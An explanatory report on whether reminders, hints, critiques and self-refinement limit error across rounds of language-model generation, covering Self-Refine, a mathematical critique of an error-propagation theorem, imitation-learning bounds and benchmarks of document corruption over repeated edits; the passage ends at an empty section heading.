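# Do intermediate prompts and self-refinement keep multi-round generation on target?

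## What does it mean to constrain error between rounds?

A large language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, predicting each piece from the text before it. In many uses, the model writes a draft, a person or a program responds, and the model writes a new draft with the old one in view. Each full generation is a *round*, and its output becomes part of the input to the next round. Lee, Kim and colleagues found in *RefineBench* (2025) that users requested some refinement in about one in ten queries in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.

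Rounds also run with no person involved. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (Alexander, 2026), one model wrote a complete data science project, with code and a short paper, and a second model graded it against a 26-item rubric. The writer then revised twice. Across seven current models, each in both roles, the average score rose from 59% to 76%. Alexander also ran the revisions without the grader's comments. Excluding one weaker model, writers averaged 74% with the same extra time but no comments, and 78% with comments. A good part of the gain therefore probably came from having another round at all.

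The gap between two rounds is where a user or a system can step in, and researchers disagree about how much stepping in achieves.

### One summary, ten rounds

A user might ask a model to summarise a long report on a flood in exactly three bullet points, in 100 to 200 words and in a formal tone. The user then asks for ten revisions, each making a small change. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) gave models nearly the same three requirements, then sent requests that conflicted with those requirements, such as adding personal anecdotes.

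In round 3 the user asks for the cost of repairs to be included, and the model adds it as a fourth bullet. In round 4 the model keeps all four bullets, so the new draft inherits the error. In round 5 the user asks for a livelier opening, and the tone turns chatty. This is a *fresh error*, meaning one introduced in the current round. The *propagation factor* is the share of one round's error that passes into the next. *Drift* is the movement of outputs away from the original goal over successive rounds.

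Constraining error between rounds means lowering the propagation factor, for example by putting something between rounds 3 and 4 that makes the extra bullet less likely to survive. This does not directly prevent new errors. Even if every round removed all earlier mistakes, the tenth draft would still contain any mistakes introduced in the tenth round.

### What can go between two drafts

A *reminder* restates the original goal, such as three bullets, 100 to 200 words and a formal tone, without adding anything new. It may help when the original instruction is far back in the input, followed by nine drafts and nine requests. But the model must still detect that the current draft has four bullets. Dongre and colleagues used reminders in this strict sense, restating the user's goal at fixed turns of a conversation.

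A *hint* adds information about the target or how to reach it, for instance that the repair cost belongs in the bullet about damage. That information can be wrong. *H²R* (2026) reports a test in which a model answered two intermediate questions and used its answers as hints for a final question. It got the final question right 57.1% of the time when both hints were correct and 23.8% when both were wrong. Some of that difference may be due to difficulty, since the problems where both hints were wrong were probably harder.

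A *critique* states what is wrong with a draft. In *self-refinement*, a model repeatedly critiques and rewrites its own draft. This is called *intrinsic self-correction* when no information from outside the model enters the loop. In their survey of the field, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) require that the model have the same information for the first answer as for the correction. Such a critique adds no outside facts, but it may help by giving the model a second look, on the hypothesis that recognising an error is easier than avoiding it. For example, the model can count the bullets in a finished draft, which it could not do while writing the first one.

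Researchers disagree about how much revision helps. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) reports results for up to five revision passes on the MalAlgoQA question set, measuring how much each pass contributed towards the correct answer. When a model kept revising its own output, the gains levelled off immediately. Showing the model another model's answer helped only if the other model was stronger, and only at the first step.

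*External feedback* is information about the draft from outside the model, such as a word counter's result of 231. It can come from tests, tools, proof checkers, people or another model. A *verifier* is anything that judges whether a draft is correct. Exact verifiers that need little compute exist for the flood summary's length and bullets, but not for its tone.

Such feedback can have a very large effect. Lee and colleagues scored answers to 1,000 hard problems against checklists. When they told Claude Opus 4.1 which items its last answer had failed, its score rose 79.7 points to 98.4% by the fifth turn. When proprietary reasoning models, including Opus 4.1, had to find the faults themselves, their scores changed by between −0.8 and +2.6 points. The gain with feedback probably overstates what ordinary feedback would do, because the feedback and the scores came from the same checklist.

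Real messages often combine external feedback with a reminder. In "You have four bullets and the brief asked for three", the first half is feedback and the second half is a reminder. An experiment that sends only that sentence cannot show which half improved the output.

### The Self-Refine loop

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known form of self-refinement. A single model performs every step, with a different prompt for each and no extra training.

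1. Draft. The model receives the task, along with a few worked examples, and writes a first version.
2. Feedback. The same model receives the task and the draft and writes a critique. The examples in this prompt show feedback that points to a particular phrase and proposes a particular change. For the flood summary, that might be: the fourth bullet breaks the limit, so merge the repair cost into the second.
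3. Stopping rule. The loop ends after a set number of rounds, or earlier if the feedback contains a stop signal, such as a high enough score. Madaan and colleagues allowed at most four rounds.
4. Rewrite. The model receives the task together with all earlier drafts and critiques, and writes the next draft. The loop then returns to step 2.

The early exit depends on the model's own critique, so a model that overlooks its mistakes will also stop too soon.

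On seven tasks, with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4, the self-refinement loop beat a single draft by about 20 percentage points on average. Those models are long out of date, but the differences between tasks are still informative. GPT-4's dialogue responses rose from 25.4% to 74.6% on a preference measure, while its score on mathematical word problems rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. On the mathematical problems, ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases, which left the rewriting step with nothing to correct. GPT-3.5 gained nothing on them by itself, but gained 4.8 points when it was given an outside signal showing which answers were wrong.

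Most of the gain came early. On a task that asked for a sentence containing 20 to 30 given concepts, the average score rose from 29.0 to 40.3, 46.7 and 49.7 over three revisions. The content of the feedback mattered too. When ChatGPT rewrote reviews to reverse their sentiment, it scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none. Madaan and colleagues examined 35 failures in code optimisation and mathematics and traced 94% of them to feedback that misplaced the error or proposed an unsuitable fix. The other 6% came from rewrites that misapplied good feedback.

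There are reasons to discount the 20 points. Kamoi and colleagues criticize *Self-Refine* for using weak prompts for the first drafts, which made the drafts easy to improve. Several tasks also had no objective score, so the researchers either compared the outputs themselves, without knowing which method had produced each one, or had GPT-4 choose.

Madaan and colleagues also found that quality can fall as well as rise when a task has several criteria. Their example is an acronym for a long title, which the model scored for pronunciation, spelling, relevance and connotation. Over four versions, the total went from 11 to 17, 12 and 17 out of 25. Pronunciation and spelling rose and fell together, while relevance and connotation never changed. This looks more like instability than the trade-off between criteria that they describe.

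Their remedy was to keep the highest-scoring draft, which changes the algorithm as they described it, since that version returns the last draft. With this change, the final output cannot score lower than the first draft by the loop's own scoring, however much the scores vary between rounds.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in larger systems. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, they tested five research agents, programs that search the web and write long reports with citations. After feedback on the first report, the agents made over 90% of the requested edits but damaged 16–28% of the content they had previously covered. In the flood summary, this would be a revision that removes the fourth bullet as asked but loses the formal tone.

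### Three meanings of "in bounds"

Whether the ten rounds stayed in bounds depends on what one measures.

A draft passes if it meets every requirement and fails otherwise. *Accuracy* is the share of drafts that pass, and it has to stay above some level.

*Distance* is how far a draft is from the target, and it has to stay below some level. For length alone, it can be the number of words outside the permitted range. For whole conversations, Dongre and colleagues measured the gap (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) between the probabilities that the tested model and a reference model, GPT-4.1, gave to each possible next piece of text. This measures how far the tested model's behaviour is from GPT-4.1's, which is only a stand-in for the user's goal.

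*Stability* means the text stops changing. An output that another round leaves unchanged is a *fixed point*. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 revise 50 abstracts of machine learning papers ten times each. At temperature 0, a setting that removes most of the randomness in word choice, the abstracts reached a fixed point after 2.6 rounds on average. Wu and colleagues judged quality separately, because the size of an edit doesn't show whether the text improved.

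Four possible tenth drafts of the flood summary show how these measures come apart:

| Tenth draft | Meets all requirements? | Distance from target | Still changing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three bullets, 150 words, formal, with new wording every round | Yes | None | Yes |
| Three bullets, 203 words, formal, the same text since round 4 | No | Small | No |
| Six bullets, 390 words, chatty, the same text since round 3 | No | Large | No |
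| Three bullets, formal, with a length that swings between 95 and 205 words | No | Small | Yes |

The same thing happens across many runs. If a hundred runs all end at 203 words, the average distance is tiny and accuracy is zero. If 95 runs end perfectly and five describe a different flood, accuracy is 95%, which doesn't show how bad the other five are. A bound can also be too loose to be useful, such as a guarantee that no summary will exceed 5,000 words.

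Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, tracked all three properties in the same runs. They gave 19 models writing tasks with checkable constraints, such as an exact word count. Models could revise up to eight times, and after each failed draft a program listed every remaining violation. Average success ranged from 17.4% for the smallest model to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Depending on the type of constraint, 48.9% to 71.2% of failed runs ended with three identical drafts in a row. Failed runs therefore often settled on a text that still violated the constraints, though the strongest models rarely failed.

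All this evidence bears on a general claim made by Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) in *Towards Understanding Multi-Round Large Language Model Reasoning*. They argue that a model carries part of its error from each round into the next, and that the accumulated error can grow without limit unless interventions between rounds hold it down, "ensuring outputs stay within an expectation boundary". These interventions include self-refinement, debate between several models, and chain-of-thought prompting, which has the model write out its intermediate steps. They call any of these a "hint", a much broader use of the word than the one given above. By error they mean the average gap between the output and the expected output, so the boundary limits that distance. It does not guarantee how many summaries will meet all three requirements or that the text will settle, and the theorem behind it assumes that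 the intervention lowers the propagation factor.

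## What does the error-propagation theorem prove?

Xu and colleagues assume that each round's error is at most the new error introduced in that round plus a share of the previous round's error. They prove that an intervention that lowers that share and changes nothing else also lowers an upper bound on the total error, by an amount that their formula gives. They ran no experiments, so they do not show that self-refinement, debate or chain-of-thought prompting has this effect on any model. They posted the paper in March 2025, and no revised version, review or published reply seems to have appeared since.

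Whether the theorem shows that outputs stay within an "expectation boundary" depends mostly on whether the propagation factor is above or below 1, which the paper leaves open.

### From one round to ten

The argument starts from a standard result in statistical learning theory. A model's average error on new examples is at most its average error on its training examples plus an allowance for what it has not seen. The allowance shrinks as the number of training examples grows. Xu and colleagues treat the sum of these two terms as the round's own contribution, which is the fresh error, and then add an inherited part:

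Eᵣ ≤ fᵣ + γᵣ × Eᵣ₋₁

Here Eᵣ is the error in round r, fᵣ is the fresh error in that round, and γᵣ is the propagation factor from round r − 1 to round r. Round 1 has no earlier error to carry over, so its error is at most f₁.

Applying the inequality repeatedly gives the paper's Lemma 6.1. For round 3, the error is at most f₃ + γ₃f₂ + γ₃γ₂f₁. In general, the bound adds the current round's fresh error to the fresh error from each earlier round, multiplied by the propagation factors of all subsequent rounds through the current one.

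On a scale where 0 is a perfect draft and 1 is the worst possible one, a fresh error of f = 0.05 in every round and γ = 0.9 give a bound of 0.05 in round 1, 0.095 in round 2 and about 0.326 in round 10. The bound rises more slowly each time because each round adds 0.05 but removes a tenth of the previous bound. These two amounts are equal at 0.5, so the bound never passes 0.5. For any γ below 1, the limit is f/(1−γ).

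Now suppose that an intervention in every second round lowers that round's propagation factor to 0.3. The bound for round 2 is 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.065. It rises to 0.109 in round 3, which has no intervention, and falls to 0.083 in round 4. The bound continues to rise and fall this way, reaching 0.130 in round 9 and about 0.089 in round 10. The round 10 figure is a bit over a quarter of the bound without interventions.

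More than half of that 0.089 is fresh error from round 10 itself. Round 1's fresh error contributes 0.019 to the round 10 bound without interventions and less than 0.0001 with them. So interventions of this strength almost erase old errors and leave mostly recent ones.

### Why the total diverges

Xu and colleagues then combine the errors from all rounds into a weighted average, with non-negative weights that sum to 1 (Theorem 6.2). They regroup this average by the round where each error began, which gives every round a coefficient, Λ, for its total influence on itself and all later rounds. The regrouping needs no new assumption. In the example, with equal weights over ten rounds, Λ is 0.65 for round 1 and 0.10 for round 10, because an early error can affect more rounds.

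Under Theorem 6.3, the bound on this total goes to infinity as the number of rounds grows, if the fresh error f, the propagation factor γ and the weights are the same in every round. But equal weights that sum to 1 must each be 1/R, where R is the number of rounds. With γ below 1, the bound on the average then tends to f/(1−γ), which is 0.5 in the example.

For such a γ, the bound on the total goes to infinity only if each weight stays fixed as rounds are added, and then the weights no longer sum to 1. With a weight of 1 per round, the bound on the total grows from 2.07 after ten rounds to 45.5 after a hundred because it adds up more terms, while the bound for any single round stays below 0.5.

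The proof also contains a smaller mistake. Xu and colleagues call their uniform value for the fresh error a lower bound, which a divergence argument needs, but they define it with the inequality for an upper bound. Reversing the inequality fixes this, but the problem with the weights has no such fix when γ is below 1.

When γ is above 1, the bound diverges on either reading. With γ = 1.1 and the same fresh error, it is 0.80 in round 10 and 2.86 in round 20. The error scale ends at 1, so by round 20 the bound rules nothing out. Xu and colleagues assume that the loss, their measure of error, has a maximum value, and an average of errors cannot exceed that maximum. A diverging bound therefore does not mean that the drafts get worse, only that this method no longer gives a useful limit on the error.

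Any finite number of rounds gives a finite error bound, but that bound may still be far too high to be useful. The paper is therefore wrong to infer that the error stays acceptable because real uses have a finite number of rounds.

### What an intervention takes away

Theorem 6.4 supports the claim about interventions. It replaces γ with a smaller value, γ′, at chosen rounds and compares the bounds before and after. The comparison uses a value κ for each round, which is the share of that round's influence that survives the interventions. Each intervention that an error passes through multiplies its contribution by γ′/γ, which is one third in the example. κ averages the resulting factor over the current and later rounds, giving the most weight to those where the error would have mattered most.

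In the example, κ is 0.27 for round 1, so the interventions remove 73% of the influence of that round's fresh error. It is 0.68 for round 9 and 1 for round 10, the final draft, which no intervention follows. Stronger interventions and more frequent ones both reduce κ, so Xu and colleagues recommend them on the basis of the theorem.

With equal weights, the interventions lower the bound on the average error over the ten rounds from 0.207 to 0.095. The theorem gives the difference, 0.112, and Xu and colleagues present it as the reduction in the error itself. But they have subtracted one upper bound from another, and the true error can lie anywhere below each. For example, errors of 0.06 without interventions and 0.08 with them would satisfy both bounds, yet the interventions would have made the drafts worse. The subtraction would be valid if the recursion held as an equality, which is a much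 stronger assumption.

The theorem does not show that interventions are what keeps outputs within a boundary. If γ is below 1 and the total is an average, the bound has a limit of 0.5 even without intervention. Intervening every second round lowers that limit to about 0.11, which is a useful reduction. If the total is instead a growing sum, interventions slow its growth but cannot stop it, because every round still adds at least 0.05.

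The claim is closest to correct when γ is 1 or more. In that case, the bound grows without limit if there are no interventions, but stays finite if they are frequent enough that the propagation factors over a full cycle, from one intervention to the next, multiply to less than 1. With γ = 1.1 and γ′ = 0.3, one intervention every 13 rounds is enough.

That alone does not make the bound useful. With one intervention every 13 rounds, the bound eventually varies between about 6 and 21, on a scale with a maximum of 1. It varies between 0.10 and 0.16 if there is an intervention every second round. Xu and colleagues do not derive this condition, but it follows directly from their recursion.

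### Where the recursion comes from

Everything so far depends on the recursion, which Xu and colleagues introduce in a single step of an appendix. They say it can be written down if the loss is bounded and the functions involved are *Lipschitz continuous*, meaning that the output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input. They do not derive the recursion from these conditions or explain how to measure γ.

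The preceding line of the proof creates another problem because it already bounds a round's error by the fresh error alone. If that line holds when the model is working from a flawed draft, the inherited part is unnecessary and γ could be zero. The recursion makes sense only if "fresh error" means the error the model would make if given a correct earlier draft. Xu and colleagues never distinguish this from the error the model makes when given its own earlier draft.

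The proof also has a gap in how it combines probabilities. Each learning bound holds with some stated probability, such as 95%, but ten such bounds are guaranteed to hold together with a probability of only 50%. Requiring 99.5% for each would raise the joint guarantee to 95%, though it would also make the allowance slightly larger.

Later work derives recursions of this kind under explicit conditions. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought*, model a chain of thought as a series of questions and answers, with a fixed rule that builds each question from what came before. They compare the model's chain with the chain that a perfect answerer would produce. At each step, the gap between the two answers is at most

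The theorem's error bound is the model's sensitivity times the gap between the two questions, plus the largest gap between the model and the perfect answerer on any one question.

The last term is the fresh error. The gap between the questions depends on earlier gaps, multiplied by the sensitivity of the rule that builds the questions. If each question depends only on the previous answer, the propagation factor is the product of the two sensitivities. The bound on inherited error levels off when the product is below 1, grows linearly when it equals 1 and grows exponentially when it is above 1. If the rule also reuses earlier questions, errors can grow exponentially even when the product is below 1. Zhang and colleagues prove that no tighter bound is possible under these conditions by constructing a case that reaches the bound for any sensitivities.

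They also show that, without the conditions, small errors can lead to the maximum loss. For any margin, however small, they construct a model that stays within that margin of the perfect answerer on every question yet reaches the maximum loss at the end of the chain. This takes only one step where a tiny difference in an intermediate answer flips the next one. That is a serious worry for text, since one changed digit or a missing "not" can completely change the correct continuation. The existence of a useful γ is therefore a substantial assumption.

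Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Stability of Multi-Step Reasoning via Error Amplification*, measured error propagation in real models. They studied steps within one chain of reasoning, whereas Xu and colleagues analyze rounds. For each step, they separated the error the model makes when the earlier steps are correct from the error it makes when it continues from its own earlier steps. They then used derivatives of the model's output with respect to its input to calculate how strongly a small change in one step can alter each later step.

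An error can reach the final step directly or through any of the steps in between. Li and colleagues multiplied the sensitivities along each route and added up the products. In the recursion of Xu and colleagues, an earlier error can affect the current draft only through the draft just before it. That fits a loop in which the model is given only its latest draft, but it fits *Self-Refine* less well, because there the model is given all its earlier drafts and critiques.

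The resulting bounds can be extremely loose. Li and colleagues fine-tuned small models to write out the steps of graph algorithms, including Bellman–Ford, which finds shortest paths. They measured how much each model's earlier errors added to its loss at the fifth step. The increase was 0.83 for Qwen-1.5B, against a bound of 6.9, and 1.84 for Llama-1B, against a bound of 4.3 million.

A different assumption about memory also changes the long-run prediction. In a recurrence from *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026), the failure probabilities of all earlier steps add to that of the next one, and their effect never fades. With a starting probability of 0.05 and a coefficient of 0.1 for the effect of earlier failures, the probability is 0.12 at step 10 and 0.79 at step 30. It keeps rising and passes 1 a few steps later, where the formula no longer applies. The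 paper calls this a "qualitative approximation" and does not fit its coefficients to data. A stronger label would be hard to justify for the recursion of Xu and colleagues.

The paper also assumes, without deriving it, that γ′ is below γ. It gives informal reasons: a chain-of-thought template restricts the intermediate steps, self-correction makes repeated small adjustments, and other agents in a debate supply information. These reasons are plausible, but other theories explain the benefit of chain-of-thought prompting differently.

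According to Zhang and colleagues, chain-of-thought prompting helps by turning an unfamiliar question into familiar ones, though errors accumulate across the steps. For example, a model that has never seen 7 × 26 can work out 7 × 2, 10 × 14, 7 × 6 and 140 + 42. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting*, likewise find that worked steps help when each step resembles something the model learned well in training and the examples in the prompt make clear what the step requires. In this report's terms, chain-of-thought prompting helps mainly by lowering fresh error in both accounts, and neither describes it as a way to block inherited error.

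### When the intervention adds errors of its own

Theorem 6.4 assumes that intervening does not change the fresh error, but in practice a hint can be wrong, and a rewrite can damage a good sentence. In the *H²R* test of self-generated hints, accuracy fell from 57.1% to 33.3% when only the first hint was wrong and to 38.1% when only the second was, though harder problems probably explain part of the drop. The researchers chose a model that made enough mistakes to study. Stronger models rarely got the intermediate questions wrong, so this source of error is probably smaller for them.

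The recursion can include such errors. Let E be the current error and let *a* be the extra fresh error that the intervention introduces. Treating the recursion as an equality, the next round's error is f + γE without the intervention and f + a + γ′E with it. The intervention lowers the error only if

E > a / (γ − γ′)

This break-even condition follows from the recursion, but Xu and colleagues do not state it. If the intervention adds 0.10 error and lowers the propagation factor from 0.9 to 0.3, the threshold is 0.10/0.6, or about 0.167. Below that, the intervention adds more error than it removes.

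In the running example, the error without interventions first passes 0.167 in round 4. Someone who intervenes at every second round from the start is therefore too early:

| Round | No intervention | Every second round, no added error | Every second round, 0.10 added each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 0.095 | 0.065 | 0.165 |
| 3 | 0.136 | 0.109 | 0.199 |
| 4 | 0.172 | 0.083 | 0.210 |
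| 5 | 0.205 | 0.124 | 0.239 |
| 6 | 0.234 | 0.087 | 0.222 |
| 9 | 0.306 | 0.130 | 0.252 |
| 10 | 0.326 | 0.089 | 0.226 |

The error-prone intervention makes rounds 2 to 5 worse and helps only from round 6. By round 10, it achieves about 42% of the error-free version's improvement. Waiting until round 5 and then intervening in every round would do slightly better, with an error of 0.214 in round 10.

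An intervention that helps a weaker model can harm a stronger one at every round. If the fresh error were 0.01 instead of 0.05, the error without interventions would level off at 0.10, below the threshold of 0.167. This assumes that *a* stays at 0.10. A stronger model would probably write better hints and critiques too, so whether the intervention helps depends on whether the fresh error or *a* falls faster.

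Li and colleagues measured a trade-off of this kind, but they changed how the model was trained instead of intervening between rounds. They fine-tuned Qwen-1.5B while rounding its weights to a small number of levels. Coarser rounding made the model less sensitive to errors in earlier steps but usually made each step less accurate.

On Dijkstra's algorithm, another shortest-path method, going from full precision to 1-bit weights cut the measured total amplification from 34.4 to 9.3. Accuracy improved from 73.1% to 76.2%, even though the summed error of the individual steps rose from 1.8 to 2.9. On Bellman–Ford, going from 4-bit to 1-bit weights reduced amplification only from 166.7 to 143.6, while the summed error doubled from 1.8 to 3.6 and accuracy fell from 80.3% to 69.6%.

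The experiments tested five levels of precision on each of three tasks. Within each task, settings with lower bounds always had higher accuracy. This is the best evidence here that such a bound can help users choose between options even when its value is much too high. However, the evidence comes from one small model on narrow tasks, and measuring the sensitivities requires access to the model's internals, which users of most commercial models do not have.

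The break-even condition above compares two ways of carrying out a round that will happen anyway. That suits the setting of Xu and colleagues, in which the rounds together produce one long text. In self-refinement, the user can also stop. Stopping keeps all of the current error and adds none, so another round is worth running only if

E > (f + a) / (1 − γ′)

With the numbers above, this threshold is 0.15/0.7, or about 0.214. Even if the intervention adds no error, the threshold is 0.071, because the new round still has a fresh error of 0.05. The first draft has an error of only 0.05, so keeping it is best. This holds whenever every round has the same fresh error, since a rewrite has at least as much error as it introduces.

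For self-refinement to help in this model, rewriting must introduce less error than writing the first draft did. Suppose the first draft has an error of 0.40, and each rewrite adds a fresh error of 0.05 and keeps 0.3 of the previous draft's error. The error then falls from 0.40 to 0.17, 0.10 and 0.08, and most of the gain comes from the first rewrite. The gains on Madaan and colleagues' sentence-writing task shrank in a similar way, from 11.3 to 6.4 to 3.0 points. Gains that roughly halve each time would fit a propagation factor of about 0.5, although three numbers would also fit many other curves.

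Applying either threshold to a real system requires estimating all these quantities for that model and task. When error means the share of wrong answers, rates like these can be estimated by repeated sampling, as *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) illustrates with eight models.

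## Do errors grow from round to round when nothing intervenes?

Errors grow from round to round in some tasks. Models that repeatedly restructure a long document or extend their own code usually make it worse. But strong models can pass a short list of facts along six times and lose almost nothing. The simplest argument about long tasks implies that errors always grow, because it leaves out repair and the differences between tasks.

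### The argument that errors multiply

If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, its chance of getting all 100 steps right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. After 500 steps it is below 1%. This calculation assumes that each step has the same chance of success whatever happened before, and that the model never repairs an error. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) sets out both assumptions and links the calculation to a 2023 talk by the AI researcher Yann LeCun.

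Suppose each step has a 1% chance of making a correct run go wrong, and nothing repairs the runs that do. If error means the share of runs that have gone wrong, the recursion from the previous section has a fresh error f of 0.01 and a propagation factor γ of 0.99. The limit f/(1−γ) is then 1, so every run fails eventually. If each step also had a 10% chance of fixing a run that had gone wrong, the share of wrong runs would level off at about 9%.

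If errors at different steps aren't independent, long runs can be more or less reliable than independence would predict. An average error rate of 1% could come from one run in a hundred failing at every step while the other 99 finish without a mistake. But errors can also become more frequent as a run goes on. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) models the error per step as rising linearly with the length of a chain of reasoning, and reports that an error at one step makes an error at the next more likely.

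Even if both assumptions hold, a model can still complete long tasks. With 99% accuracy per step, it has an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake, and with 99.9% it has an even chance of completing 693. Sinha and colleagues use the formula mainly to show that a small gain in accuracy per step can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can finish.

### What copying an expert does to errors

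In imitation learning, a program learns a task by copying an expert's actions. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) starts from an earlier result by Ross and Bagnell. If the learner errs with probability ε in the situations that the expert encounters, and the penalty at each step is at most 1, then over T steps the learner's total penalty can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε.

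The square arises because a mistake can take the learner into a situation the expert never encountered. The learner wasn't trained for that situation, so it may keep making mistakes until the end. A run of mistakes can start at any of T steps and last for up to T steps.

Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which the learner predicts a sequence one item at a time. If the learner errs 1% of the time when it sees the correct previous item, the example's formula gives an average of 0.5 mistakes over 10 steps, 1.9 over 20 and 29 over 100. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the averages would be 0.1, 0.2 and 1.

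Ross and colleagues propose a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The learner performs the task itself, and the expert says what it would have done in each situation the learner reached. Those answers go into the training data, the learner retrains, and the cycle repeats. The bound on the extra cost becomes roughly uTε, which grows in proportion to T. Here ε is the error rate in the situations the learner itself reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards.

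DAgger corrects the model by training it on data from an expert. A reminder or critique between rounds doesn't change the model, so DAgger's guarantee doesn't apply to it, but the condition on u still does. u is small if the expert can recover from a mistake within a few steps, but it can be as large as T if the mistake is irreversible, and then the advantage disappears. Dropping the repair cost from the flood summary is irreversible if the model no longer has the original report.

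Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that copying alone can also keep error growth linear rather than quadratic if the learner is trained with logarithmic loss, the usual training objective for language models. Their result requires an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, a learner capable of matching that expert exactly, and a single set of rules for all steps. If the expert's actions vary at random, quadratic growth can be unavoidable.

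Rohatgi and Block (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, dropped the requirement that the learner can match the expert. A learner trained with any type of next-word-prediction objective can then be worse than the best available model by a factor that grows at least in proportion to the length of the text. This case seems more realistic, since no language model exactly matches the people who wrote its training data.

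But these are worst-case results about models that learn only by copying. Developers now also use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results on its own attempts and so exposes it to its own mistakes. How fast errors grow in current models therefore has to be measured.

### Do old mistakes cause new ones?

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs neither planning nor outside knowledge. They gave models a dictionary that assigned each of 100 common words a number from −99 to 99. In each round they named a word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. They scored whether the model had updated its own previous total correctly, which measures new errors almost directly because mistakes carried over from earlier rounds did not count again.

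The experiment used Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which answered without writing out any reasoning. All but the smallest were nearly perfect in the first round. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs by round 15. Accuracy on individual rounds also fell as the runs went on.

A longer input could explain that fall by itself. To separate the effect of length from that of earlier errors, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with histories containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy in round 100. The more errors the history contained, the worse the models did, an effect the researchers call *self-conditioning*. Much larger models, such as DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect after an error-free history but still got worse when it contained errors. A propagation factor for such a task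 has to include the new mistakes that old ones cause, as well as the old ones that survive.

Thinking before answering removed self-conditioning in the models Sinha and colleagues tested. With thinking switched on, Qwen3's accuracy in round 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. They suggest that reinforcement learning may have made these models less likely to continue a pattern. The setup also deletes the thinking from earlier rounds, which may help because the model works out each round afresh. Prompting ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove self-conditioning.

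I would not extend this to all tasks, because *Contextual Drag* points the other way.

 *Contextual Drag* (2026) reports that reasoning models, including frontier ones, still do worse when their input contains a failed attempt at the same problem.

Sinha and colleagues also told the model between rounds to recheck its total and recalculate it if necessary. Gemma3 models improved in the early rounds, but the extra text made them reach their maximum input length sooner, and accuracy then collapsed. The thinking Qwen3 models barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the recheck. Deleting all but the most recent rounds worked better, though that method suits this task because only the last total matters.

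Deleting the record of a mistake can hurt an agent when the mistake has changed something outside the conversation, such as a file. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) reports this result and raises it as an objection to experiments with artificial histories.

### Documents that models edit twenty times

In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured how errors grow from round to round in real documents. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 fields of work, from accounting to music notation, and they ran 19 models on it in the spring of 2026.

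The method relies on edits that a second instruction can undo. For example, a model splits an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back into one file in date order. A perfect model would recover the original. A program written for each field compares the content of the two versions and ignores harmless differences in form, such as 0.2 kg of butter in a recipe becoming 200 g. Ingredients and steps each count for 40% of a recipe's score, and tips count for 20%.

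Ten such round trips make 20 interactions. Each interaction is a new session in which the model sees the current documents but not the earlier conversation, so an error can carry over only through the documents. This setup is therefore closer to the recursion of Xu and colleagues than the running total is.

The three best models lost 25% of the content on average, and all 19 models lost 50% on average. The last column below shows what the score would have been if every round trip had lost the same share as the first.

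| Model | Score after 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | After 20, at the initial rate of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 72.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55.6 |

The damage kept growing, but more slowly than it would if errors multiplied from round to round. In a longer test with 100 interactions, GPT-5.4 fell below 60% and was still declining, though at a lower rate.

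The errors were few but severe. About 80% of the total loss came from critical failures, which Laban and colleagues define as round trips that lose at least 10 points. Many round trips were almost perfect. By the end, 55% of GPT-5.4's runs had at least one critical failure.

In their figures, GPT-5.4 had a critical failure in 14% of first round trips. Among runs with none in the first seven round trips, only about 5% had their first in each of the last three. Difficult documents probably failed early, and the repetition of edits within a run may also have lowered the later rate. These figures don't show whether a damaged document deteriorates faster than an intact one.

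Performance after a few interactions is a poor predictor of performance after many. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored nearly the same after two interactions (91.5 and 91.1), but after twenty GPT-5 scored 48.3 and Kimi K2.5 scored 64.1. Document length also had a larger effect in longer runs. Each additional 1,000 tokens (word pieces) lowered GPT-5.4's score by about 0.7 points after two interactions and 3.6 after twenty.

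Python code was the main exception, with 17 of the 19 models preserving it almost perfectly. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* adds that the research measured how well content was preserved, not whether users got what they wanted, and that commercial systems can reduce the damage with checks between steps. The researchers' own simple setup, which let models run code and edit files, made the results slightly worse.

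No results for models from late 2026 seem to be available. GPT-4o scored 14.7 after twenty interactions, and GPT-5.4, released 16 months later, scored 71.5, so newer models very likely lose less than 25%.

### Code that agents keep extending

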